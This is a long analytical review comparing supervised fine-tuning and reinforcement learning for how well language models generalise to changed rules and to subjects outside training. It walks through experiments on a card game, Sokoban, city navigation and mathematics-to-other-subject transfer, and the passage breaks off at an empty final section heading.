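An agent in an unfamiliar home has to discover that its old search pattern no longer works. Adapting should be easier when the prompt states exactly what has changed. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested models in this easier situation in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, and the title became a slogan for the difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

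### A card game and a walk through the city

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and has to write an equation that equals 24 and uses each card's number exactly once. Under the rules in the training prompt, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. Under those in the test prompt, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every test hand contained at least one of them. The model first lists the cards, then their numbers, then the equation.

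*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an ace, a 3, a king and a 6, a hand that has a solution under both rules.

| | Trained rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 1, 3, 10, 6 | 1, 3, 13, 6 |
| Formula | (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24 | (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 = 24 |

The old formula no longer works under the new rule, because 13 × 3 − 6 is 33. The model has to read the king as 13 and then find a different formula, and it can fail at either step. In one of Chu and colleagues' examples, the response lists the right numbers but gives the formula (1 + 6) × 3 + 13, which equals 34.

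In the second task, V-IRL, the model navigates real city streets by following written directions, choosing one action at a time. It was trained to turn by compass direction, such as north or southwest, and then tested on turning left, right, slightly left or slightly right. This change is very mild, at least in the paper's examples. Their directions contain both kinds of word, as in "First, turn left to face east," so the model only has to pick "left" instead of "east".

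Both tasks have a text version and an image version, which uses pictures of the cards or photographs of the streets. Chu and colleagues used one model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. They gave it some SFT on each task, then continued from the same checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using about the same amount of computation for each. Each SFT demonstration paired a prompt with a single correct response. In RL, the model received feedback from a checking program when it was wrong and could try again, up to five times per hand of cards. A correct equation earned 5 points, a legal equation with the wrong result lost 1, and most illegal ones lost 3. The models could also retry during the tests, and a hand counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

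When the researchers applied RL directly to Llama, without the initial SFT, no run improved. The model wrote long, unstructured replies, in one case starting a Python program to search for the formula, and the checking program could not find an answer to reward. The need for SFT may be specific to Llama. LeslieTrue (2025) notes on the GitHub page for the study's code that other models might not need SFT first, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained without it.

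### What happened on the new rules

The table shows success rates in per cent. The first four rows test a changed rule, and the last two keep the rule but change what the model sees. For navigation under changed rules, the score is the share of correct steps.

| Test | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new face-card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
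| Cards in images, new face-card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, left and right | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation in images, left and right | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards in images, red suits after training on black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation in images, cities worldwide after training on New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Every score fell with more SFT and rose with RL. The collapse in text navigation is the most striking, since the model had been getting four steps in five right. In a typical failure from the paper, which became more common as SFT continued, the model answers "northwest" even though the prompt allows only left and right turns.

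The scoring probably makes this collapse look more general than it was. The routes in the paper's examples begin with a turn, and a run ends after two wrong attempts at a step. A model that failed only at turns would therefore never reach the straight stretches, which it should still get right because moving forward is the same action under both rules.

Scores for single steps can also overstate how well a model does the whole task. In the image version with the changed rule, models trained with either method completed at most 1 per cent of whole routes. A model that gets 45 per cent of steps right would finish a ten-step route about 0.03 per cent of the time if its errors were independent.

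In the test on other cities, the scores correspond to 3 of the benchmark's 18 routes before training, 2 after SFT and 14 after RL. The model therefore lost a single route after SFT and gained 11 after RL, when its score far exceeded the previous best of 44.0 per cent.

SFT did poorly on pictures of cards, even under the rule used in training. Chu and colleagues tried ten more settings, and none clearly raised the model's performance above 30 per cent. RL improved the model's ability to recognise the cards, whereas more SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT improved the model's fit to the tokens of the formula while worsening its fit to the few tokens that name the cards. This is plausible, because the SFT loss gives every token equal weight, but they did not test it.

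### From the result to the slogan

The slogan is broader than the experiment supports. Both models began with SFT, so the comparison is between continuing SFT and switching to RL. It also covers only one base model and two tasks.

In the text card game, RL raises the score on the new rule by only 3.5 points, and the model still fails on 85 per cent of the hands. Jin and colleagues tested on 234 hands when they repeated the experiment. With a test of that size, the gain would be about eight hands, and each score would have a standard error of about two points. This gain could therefore be chance, although the loss after SFT is too large to be. All six scores rose after RL, which makes the case for it stronger.

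The gain also grew with the number of attempts the model had at each hand. RL improved its score on the new rule by 0.48 points with one attempt, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five, and 5.99 with ten. RL may therefore have partly taught the model to use the checking program's messages.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained on demonstrations without long chains of thought. Their card-game responses go straight from the four numbers to the finished formula, though a person would usually have to try several combinations. The model had to do this search inside the network or memorize which formulas went with which numbers.

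The training prompts also always stated the same rule, so a model could fit the data just as well without using the sentence about face cards. The letter models trained only on rotate–shift had the same problem.

Chu and colleagues also tried more varied data, running SFT on examples whose prompts contained earlier wrong attempts and the checking program's messages, but the score on the new rule still fell. They concluded that the cause was "the fundamental nature of SFT training rather than the SFT data". However, the experiment varied the attempts while keeping the face-card rule fixed, so it could not show whether the fixed rule caused the drop.

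The prompts printed in the paper's appendix also contain a contradiction. The task description gives face cards their new values of 11, 12 and 13, but the description of the output format still counts them as 10. This may be a mistake only in the figure. If the actual test prompts contained the same contradiction, some of the failures would be hard to attribute to the model.

### Varying the rule in the prompt

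In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) propose that SFT teaches a model to ignore whatever never changes in its prompts. They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The Sokoban training prompts named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts renamed them, for example 1 for up and 2 for down.

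After SFT on answers alone, the Llama model solved 92 per cent of Sokoban puzzles with the usual names and none with new ones. The researchers then gave it the new names but had the scoring program accept only the old ones, so a model that followed its instructions would fail. Llama solved 90 per cent of the puzzles, which shows that it could still play Sokoban but was ignoring the new names. In the card game, it solved 68 per cent of hands when the program scored them by the old rule, close to its 71 per cent in the ordinary test. Qwen behaved the same way in Sokoban but not in the card game, where it scored 1 per cent under the old rule. The explanation that the models ignore changed instructions therefore fits three of the four cases.

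The obvious remedy is to vary the rule during training. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues replaced the names of the moves with four random words and stated in the prompt what each word meant. For the card game, they used several sets of values, such as 8 for every face card, or 7, 8 and 9 for the jack, queen and king.

Separately, they trained models on chains of thought. To produce these, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by RL on each task, sampled 16 responses per problem, and kept the correct ones. The RL models in the comparison first had a brief round of SFT on these responses. The table shows the percentage of card-game hands that Llama solved.

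| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Trained rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | A number from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| SFT on chains of thought | 96 | 91 | 86 | 80 | 18 |
| SFT on chains of thought, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 23 |
| Brief SFT, then RL | 92 | 87 | 76 | 65 | 37 |

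These results separate two difficulties that Chu and colleagues' test combined. A king that counts as 5 makes the rule new but keeps the numbers familiar, while a king that counts as 13 also requires the model to calculate with a number that never occurred in training. Varying the rule in the training prompts largely solved the first problem but barely helped with the second. Chains of thought helped with both, even when the rule in those prompts never changed, so in the card game the lack of chains of thought seems to have mattered more than the fixed prompt.

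In Sokoban, the models needed both. The next table shows the percentage of puzzles Qwen solved. The training puzzles had one box on a 6 by 6 grid.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Usual names | Letters as names | Random symbols as names | Two boxes, 10 by 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT on answers, varied names | 91 | 92 | 84 | 9 |
| SFT on chains of thought | 100 | 73 | 22 | 28 |
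| SFT on chains of thought, varied names | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Brief SFT, then RL | 90 | 76 | 55 | 10 |

These experiments refute the claim that SFT must fail when a rule changes. They are less conclusive about whether SFT is as good as RL. The chains of thought came from a model that RL had already trained on the same tasks, so the student may have inherited some of its flexibility from RL. This objection does not apply to SFT on answers with varied rules, which taught Llama to follow a new rule in most card hands without any RL. The comparison with RL was also not always demanding, since Llama solved only 43 per cent of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL. For every method, Lin and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average over the tests, but a developer could not choose a checkpoint this way without knowing the future rules.

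Varying the training prompts also changes what the test measures. A model trained on many values for a king has learned that the sentence stating the value matters, so a value of 5 is just another case. For a product, varied prompts are a good solution if its developers can guess which parts of the instructions will change.

Lin and colleagues also penalised changes to the model's parameters, to keep it close to its starting point. With the strongest penalty, Llama solved between 48 and 67 per cent of Sokoban puzzles with new names, but its score with the usual names fell from 92 to 77 per cent. Evidently, the starting model could already follow such instructions to some extent, and ordinary SFT had trained it out of doing so.

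The amount of data may matter too. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that SFT on mathematics carried over to other subjects about as well as RL did when both used the same number of rollouts.

### What RL restores

If SFT erodes an ability the model once had, the results depend on when in training researchers test for it. Chu and colleagues compared RL with the end of a long SFT run, while Jin and colleagues saved many checkpoints during training and tested each under both rules.

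In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), an earlier version of their study, Jin, Lv and colleagues report that the Llama model solved 17.52 per cent of hands under the new rule early in SFT. This fell to 8.97 per cent by the end of SFT, and RL brought it back up to 15.38 per cent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the three scores were 19.67, 17.09 and 19.66 per cent. The researchers conclude that RL mostly restored what SFT had taken away.

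Throughout SFT, the loss on new hands under the trained rule kept falling and accuracy on them kept rising. A developer who watched only these numbers would not have seen the usual warning sign of overfitting and would have had no reason to stop training.

Llama had learned the response format by about checkpoint 50. Between checkpoints 50 and 140, it became worse at writing face cards as 11, 12 and 13, but better at finding a formula when it did get the numbers right. At first the improvement in arithmetic outweighed the card errors, so accuracy on the new rule rose until about checkpoint 140 and then declined. Lin and colleagues saw the same decline in following the rule. Their models mostly obeyed new instructions early in SFT but soon stopped.

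Jin and colleagues also started RL from different points in SFT. The table shows some of the results for Qwen, as the percentage of hands solved.

| SFT checkpoint | Trained rule, before RL | Trained rule, after RL | New rule, before RL | New rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| 400 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 1,200 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 17.5 | 12.0 |
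| 1,600 | 67.5 | 73.1 | 12.8 | 9.8 |

RL helped most when it started from checkpoints in the middle of the run, and it made performance on the new rule worse when it started from late ones. The researchers attribute this to RL learning from the contrast between good and bad attempts, which is small when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed. For Llama, RL restored performance only from checkpoints that solved roughly 40 to 80 per cent of hands under the trained rule. Chu and colleagues had found a similar limit in navigation, where RL could not restore performance in a model that long SFT had left with less than 1 per cent accuracy on the new rule.

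The best score on the new rule after RL, 19.7 per cent, only equals the best score during SFT. The early SFT checkpoint with that score was still a weaker model, because it solved 20.1 per cent of hands under the trained rule, compared with 47.7 per cent for the model after RL. With RL, the model kept most of what SFT had taught it about the game without the loss on the new rule. The SFT peak is also the highest of many noisy scores. Its standard error is about 2.6 points with 234 hands, and the scores before RL do not fall steadily.

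It is less clear why RL restores the model's ability to follow a new rule, because the RL training prompts also stated that face cards count as 10, so the model was never rewarded for reading a king as 13. Jin and colleagues suggest that RL helps because some hands have several solutions. If the demonstration gives (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1), SFT makes the equally correct (10 × 3) − (6 × 1) less likely, whereas RL rewards both. Rewarding both could reduce the model's dependence on memorised formulas, but it does not directly explain why the model would follow the new rule again.

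They looked for an answer in the weights by splitting each weight matrix into three parts:

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U and V are directions, called singular vectors, and Σ contains the singular values, which determine how strongly the matrix stretches its input along each direction. Restoring the singular values from an early checkpoint in a late one changed almost nothing. Restoring the directions had a large effect, and in Llama, restoring some of them recovered part of the performance on the new rule. This difference is less informative than it sounds, because a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has only 4,096 singular values, while the directions account for the other 16.8 million or so degrees of freedom. Almost any change from training will therefore show up mainly in the directions.

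The finding suggested a modified form of SFT that blocks updates along the most important directions. In a first trial on the card game, the modified method scored 7.7 per cent on the new rule at checkpoint 1,200, compared with 4.7 per cent for ordinary SFT, and the two methods performed almost equally on the trained rule. Even with this protection, the model's score on the new rule had halved from 15.4 per cent at checkpoint 100.

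## From mathematics to other subjects

The prompt in the card game specified exactly what had changed, but when a model trained on mathematics gets a chemistry question, nothing in the prompt indicates which parts of its training still apply. Checking a result or trying another approach when one fails should help in both subjects, while ending every reply with a number should not. Developers often use mathematics to train reasoning because a program can check the answers, so they need to know how much of what a model learns from it is useful in other subjects.

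### Evidence that RL carries over better

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They sorted 12 benchmarks into three groups: mathematics; reasoning in science, programming, planning and medicine; and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, answering questions about a passage and spotting made-up statements.

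To measure transfer, they first computed the average relative gain over the benchmarks in each group g:

ΔR_g = average of (score after training − score before) / score before

The transferability index is this gain as a percentage of the gain in mathematics:

TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math

If a model's mathematics scores double on average and its scores in another group rise by half, the index for that group is 50. A negative index means the model improved at mathematics and got worse at the other tasks.

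All nine publicly available SFT models in the comparison had a negative index on the non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. On reasoning in other subjects, eight of the nine SFT models had a positive index too, so the SFT and RL models differed mainly on the non-reasoning tasks.

This comparison is unfair to SFT, because seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, while all six RL models started from base models. Instruction-tuned models are better at following instructions to begin with, so their scores can fall further. On IFEval, one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 80.0 to 47.7 per cent after SFT, while another rose from 47.4 to 48.4 per cent after RL, so their final scores were almost the same.

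Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment in which they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, using either SFT or RL with verifiable rewards. For SFT, Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. They made one dataset with long chains of thought and another with Qwen3-32B's shorter direct responses. The table shows the scores in per cent.

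| Test | Base model | SFT, long chains | SFT, short responses | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
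| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL improved every score. SFT on long chains improved science scores about as much as RL did and planning scores more, but it lowered scores in programming and on all four non-reasoning tasks.

The individual scores are more informative than the index, which depends heavily on tests where the base model did badly. The score on ACPBench rose from 10.7 to 68.6 per cent, a relative gain of more than 500 per cent that outweighs the other results in its group. Applying the formula to the scores in the table gives an index for other reasoning of about 86 for SFT on long chains and 84 for RL, but the paper lists 68.6 and 79.6. A small gain in mathematics also exaggerates the index. SFT on short responses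 has an index of −250 on non-reasoning tasks, compared with −41 for SFT on long chains, even though its average score on those tasks is higher.

The researchers also measured how far training had moved each model's predictions from the base model's. On IFEval prompts, the KL divergence was 0.283 after SFT on short responses and 0.019 after RL. In one example, a user asked the model to repeat the request and then write a resignation email. The RL model did both. The model trained on long chains reasoned about the instructions, repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens and never wrote the email.

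Changes in the models' internal activity explain less of the difference in scores. Huan and colleagues reduced this activity to its two main directions of variation and measured how far its average had moved. On non-reasoning tasks, it moved about as far after RL (36.9) as after SFT on long chains (38.2). However, the RL model averaged 53.2 per cent on these tasks, while the SFT model averaged 21.1 per cent.

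### Wrong answers or unread ones

The HaluEval scores are too low to be a measure of knowledge. The test consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half of them right, but the SFT models got 2 or 3 per cent. A model can score this badly if its answers don't have a yes or no in the place the scoring program checks.

Huan and colleagues' results for Qwen3-14B, the finished model released by Qwen's developers, support the same conclusion. This model can either write a chain of thought or answer directly. On HaluEval, it scored 5.5 per cent with a chain of thought and 70.7 per cent without one. On IFEval, it scored 42.9 per cent with a chain of thought and 90.5 per cent without one. Both modes use the same weights, so the model had not forgotten how to do the tasks.

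Identifying a model's answer in its output is a common problem in testing language models. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that sometimes puts its answer to a multiple-choice question in a box and sometimes writes out the text of the option instead of its letter. Fixed rules cannot cover every such format. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, 2025) found that the usual ways of scoring multiple-choice questions often underestimate what models can do.

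Format does not explain everything in the table. Failing to produce a usable answer is a real fault, since a user who asks for an email gets nothing from a model that never finishes its reasoning. But this differs from losing knowledge and may be easier to fix. Bai and colleagues also found that skills on physics problems were more even after RL than after SFT, so the contrast is not limited to yes-or-no questions.

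### The dip and the recovery

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* offers another explanation for poor transfer: researchers stopped training too soon. The experiment used the same base model and teacher as Huan and colleagues' study. It trained the model on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with one long chain of thought that ended in a verified answer. After one epoch, the model's mathematics score on the 2024 AIME had risen from 14.7 to 44.3 per cent. It had gained less than 3 points on GPQA-Diamond and lost about 10 on IFEval, which resembles the earlier result.

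The researchers then trained for eight epochs, or 640 updates, and tested checkpoints along the way. The table shows averages over three runs with different random seeds.

| Updates | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | IFEval (%) | Average length of a GPQA response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 41.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
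| 40 | 88.1 | 40.3 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 51.7 | 48.2 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 63.4 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

Every score dropped at first and later rose above the base model's. Mathematics recovered within 40 updates, but instruction following took about 320. In the main run, GPQA-Diamond rose from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent and LiveCodeBench from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent. (The paper gives the base model's GPQA score as 44.1 per cent in one place and 41.8 in others.) The training also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

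The scores may have fallen because the model learned to write long responses before it learned to bring them to a conclusion. After 20 updates, a quarter of an epoch, the average response to a science question was more than 23 times its original length. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so many responses probably ran out of space before they reached an answer.

One geometry problem illustrates the difference. After 40 updates, the model derived an equation it could not solve, detected several times that it was stuck, and continued until it hit the limit. After 640 updates, it made an arithmetic mistake, solved the problem again by another method, detected that the results disagreed, and went back to correct the faulty step.

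Stopping too soon explains only part of Huan and colleagues' results. Their SFT run lasted about 138 updates with batches twice as large, so it should have been well past the dip. The model in the table scored 61.7 per cent on IFEval after 160 updates, while Huan and colleagues' model finished at 42.3. On HaluEval, the longer study's score rose from 54.7 to 76.0 per cent after one epoch, while Huan and colleagues' fell to 2.3. The longer study scored IFEval only on the text after the chain of thought, and this kind of difference in scoring probably accounts for much of the disagreement.

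Recovery was also less complete in some other models, where reasoning carried over more reliably than instruction following. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B fell from 31.6 to 9.6 per cent on GPQA-Diamond and then climbed to 50.2, but its IFEval score ended at 42.3 per cent, down from 55.2. InternLM2.5-20B also gained in science and lost a little on IFEval.

Training on other subjects can transfer too. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same number of programming problems with long chains of thought. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 14.7 to 60.3 per cent, not far below the 66.0 per cent it reached with mathematics data. It also scored 66.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench, higher than the model trained on mathematics.

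### Repeating examples

Training for eight epochs instead of one gives the model more updates and more exposure to each example. To separate these effects, the researchers fixed the number of updates at 640 and the batch size at 32. One model trained on about 2,500 examples eight times, and another trained on about 20,000 once.

| Training data | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | IFEval (%) |
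|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 examples, eight times | 61.7 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 examples, once | 48.0 | 46.8 | 45.4 | 59.8 |

Repetition was clearly better, although the model saw only an eighth as many different examples. Long chains of thought are hard to predict on a first pass, and a few thousand of them may already contain most of the habits the model needs to learn. More examples still helped when the number of epochs stayed the same. The main run, which repeated all 20,480 examples eight times, did better than both models in the table, though it used about eight times as much computation.

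Repeating the training data can eventually do harm, though scores held up or kept improving over 16 epochs with the usual declining learning rate. With a constant learning rate twice as high, scores fell in most subjects, including mathematics, and responses grew longer again. A developer could watch for longer responses as a warning sign, without testing every subject.

### Which solutions carry over

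The dataset matters as much as the schedule. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight epochs on each of four datasets, each with about 20,000 examples. Three used the same mathematics problems. The first included long chains of thought, the second kept only the step-by-step summary and answer, and the third used solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection whose human-written solutions are often short and sometimes skip steps. The fourth dataset came from Countdown, a number game like the one in Park and colleagues' experiments. The table shows the scores in per cent.

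| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long chains of thought | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, summaries only | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, NuminaMath solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long chains of thought | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

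Training on the NuminaMath solutions lowered every score in the table, even in mathematics, and training longer recovered little or none of the loss. Someone who tested SFT with only these solutions would conclude that SFT does not transfer to other subjects. A similar lesson follows from Peng and colleagues' comparison of theorem descriptions with ordinary solutions.

The Countdown result is more surprising. The game needs only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, yet training on it almost tripled the model's AIME score and added about 9 points in graduate-level science. The traces contain no chemistry and very little mathematics, so the model must have applied knowledge it already had. It could learn from the traces how to try a combination, check it, and go back when it fails.

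These comparisons do not completely isolate the effect of such habits, because long chains of thought also contain far more tokens than summaries, so the model received more training from the same number of examples. On IFEval, training on summaries gave the best score and training on Countdown reduced the score slightly, which suggests that learning to search for solutions helps little on tasks that don't need a search.

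### Weaker models

When the researchers trained Qwen3 base models of four sizes on the same long mathematics traces, the benefit depended strongly on size. The 14-billion-parameter model improved in nearly every subject. The 8- and 4-billion-parameter models recovered from the dip but gained less, with the 8-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score rising only from 29.1 to 31.0 per cent. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test, including mathematics.

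The smaller models also kept writing very long responses after the larger ones had become more concise. The researchers conclude that weak models copy the appearance of long reasoning without learning its purpose. The student model in Li, Cao and colleagues' study did the same after training on traces with most of their steps removed.

Size alone does not determine the gain. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than any of these Qwen models, but training on Countdown barely improved its mathematics, raising its MATH-500 score from 53.7 to 54.5 per cent. The researchers suggest that it lacked the mathematical knowledge to use the search habits. When trained on the mathematics traces instead, it improved from 20.9 to 41.4 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. A model with a low starting score can therefore still benefit, particularly if part of the low score comes from not answering in the right format.

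### Giving SFT as many attempts as RL

Even a long SFT run may use much less data than RL. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the RL model generated 16 responses to each problem it drew, about 1.1 million in total, while the SFT model trained on one solution per problem. Hou and colleagues studied SFT with a comparable number of responses.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B by RL on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. For SFT, they collected responses to the same problems from the finished RL model and from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. They tested all the resulting models on five mathematics benchmarks and 12 others covering science, planning, medicine, common sense and several languages.

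With one correct response per problem, SFT matched RL in mathematics but not in general reasoning. RL raised the average over the 12 other tests from 33.8 to 43.8 per cent. SFT reached 38.7 per cent when trained on the RL model's responses and 34.9 per cent when trained on Qwen3-14B's. The best mixture, with 70 per cent of its responses from the RL model, reached 40.1 per cent.

The researchers then matched the amount of data in three ways:

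- **Solvable problems.** They kept one correct response for each of the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during RL. This gave better general reasoning than the larger set, perhaps because problems beyond the model's reach were harmful.
- **Correct rollouts.** They gave SFT as many correct responses to each problem as the model had produced during RL, 39,623 in all. General reasoning came close to the RL model's.
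- **All rollouts.** They added 98,641 responses with wrong answers, for a total of 138,264. With responses from the RL model, the average reached 43.7 per cent, practically the same as after RL.

Imitating wrong answers may help because most of these responses went wrong late or in only a few places. Hou and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge 10,000 of them from each dataset, and it rated the intermediate reasoning as correct or mostly correct in 91 per cent of cases. With another model as judge, the figure was 82 per cent. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong responses with new correct ones made no clear difference to the average, which was 43.4 per cent. The student model in Li, Cao and colleagues' study also learned nearly as much from traces with wrong answers as from correct ones.

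At the full size, a mixture with 90 per cent of its responses from the RL model and 10 per cent from Qwen3-14B scored 44.4 per cent, slightly more than RL. This is weak evidence that SFT can beat RL, because each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the choice of test questions alone, and the researchers did not repeat the training with different seeds. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the same mixture scored 41.3 per cent, below the RL model's 42.5, and the best mixture, with half its responses from each model, scored 42.6. A safer conclusion is that SFT matched RL on both base models.

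More computation does not explain the improvement. When Hou and colleagues trained on smaller sets for more epochs, keeping the total amount of training about the same, general reasoning got worse. Repetition did help in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, possibly because seeing twenty thousand long traces once was not enough to bring the model out of the dip. Hou and colleagues had far more responses, including several to the same problem, and repeating one solution may teach a model less than showing it another way to solve the problem.

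### Common and rare methods

Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they contain more uncommon methods. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each response and merged the labels into 138 categories, such as modular arithmetic, proof by contradiction and the pigeonhole principle. A few methods appeared very often and most were rare. The researchers counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times in a dataset. The dataset with one response per problem from the RL model covered 101 methods, and the one with eight responses per problem covered 132. The responses produced during RL covered 137.

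Part of this increase follows from the definition. A method that appears 20 times in a dataset will appear about 160 times in one eight times as large. It then counts as newly covered, although its share of the responses has not changed.

In a better test, the researchers removed rare methods by generating extra responses from the RL model and keeping only those that used the more common methods, which accounted for 80 per cent of all uses. They compared a model trained on these responses with one trained on the unfiltered data. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the model trained on the filtered responses used rare methods 455 times, including 40 times in correct responses. The other model used them 550 times, including 108 times in correct responses.

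So training on rare methods makes a model use them more often and more successfully in other subjects. But 68 additional correct responses amount to only about half a percentage point on a test with some 12,000 questions. Rare methods may help in ways these labels do not capture, but their direct use explains little of the 5-point gain from larger datasets.

Hou and colleagues also prove results for a very simple model with a single attention layer, in which each question has K correct answers that stand for different methods. SFT learns a method well enough to use it on new questions if at least 1/log K of the training answers use that method. If at most 1/K of them do, the model gives the right answer with a probability of at most one half. With 100 methods, these thresholds are about 22 per cent and 1 per cent. RL learns every method equally well in this model because it rewards all correct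 answers alike.

The theorem supports the idea that SFT neglects rare methods, but it does not explain why a larger dataset would help, because adding responses from the same source doesn't change each method's expected share. RL in practice also treats correct solutions less evenly than RL in the theorem. Matsutani and colleagues found that it removed some of a model's correct solutions as well as many incorrect ones.

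### Format again, and what SFT inherits from RL

Answer format may explain some of the gap that the larger datasets closed. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score roughly 10 per cent. After SFT on one response per problem from Qwen3-14B, the model scored 1.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 0.8 per cent on a variant, MMLU-Pro+. The training prompts included an instruction to put the final answer in a box, but a common scoring rule for MMLU-Pro matches the words "answer is" followed by a letter. Under that rule, a correct letter in a box would count as wrong.

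The table shows how much these two tests affect the comparison. The last column is recalculated from Hou and colleagues' scores for each test.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Average of all 12 tests (%) | Average without the two MMLU-Pro tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's responses | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, RL model's responses | 38.7 | 43.2 |
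| SFT, 70 per cent from the RL model | 40.1 | 44.5 |

Without these tests, RL's lead over the best mixture shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.2, even with only one response per problem. The averages for the larger datasets include the same two tests, so part of the apparent benefit of more data could come from learning to answer in a form that the scoring program accepts. RL's gain may also be inflated. The base model scored 9.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro, about what guessing would give. Nearly nine tenths of RL's total gain came from four of the 12 tests, including both versions of MMLU-Pro.

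Format is probably not the whole explanation. The RL prompts also included instructions to box the answer, yet the RL model scored 45.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, the MMLU-Pro prompt itself included an instruction to put a letter in a box, and Qwen3-14B-Base improved from 61.8 to 74.4 per cent after SFT on long mathematics traces. Rescoring Hou and colleagues' saved responses with a more flexible rule would show how many answers the program missed.

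The source of the data limits the conclusion more seriously. SFT matched RL only when many of its training responses came from a model that RL had already trained on the same problems. When all 138,264 responses came from Qwen3-14B instead, SFT averaged 36.7 per cent, 7 points below RL. On Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT with the same kind of data scored 2.8 points below RL. To match RL with SFT in this way, a developer has to run RL first, which already produces a model that performs equally well.

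A stronger teacher can sometimes remove the need to run RL on the student. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* also compares SFT on Qwen3-32B's long traces with RL, using the same base model, problems, batch size and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, including those in programming and science, though the two methods used different amounts of computation. But Qwen3-32B's training included RL, so here too the student learned from reasoning that RL had helped to produce.

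## Effects outside the training task

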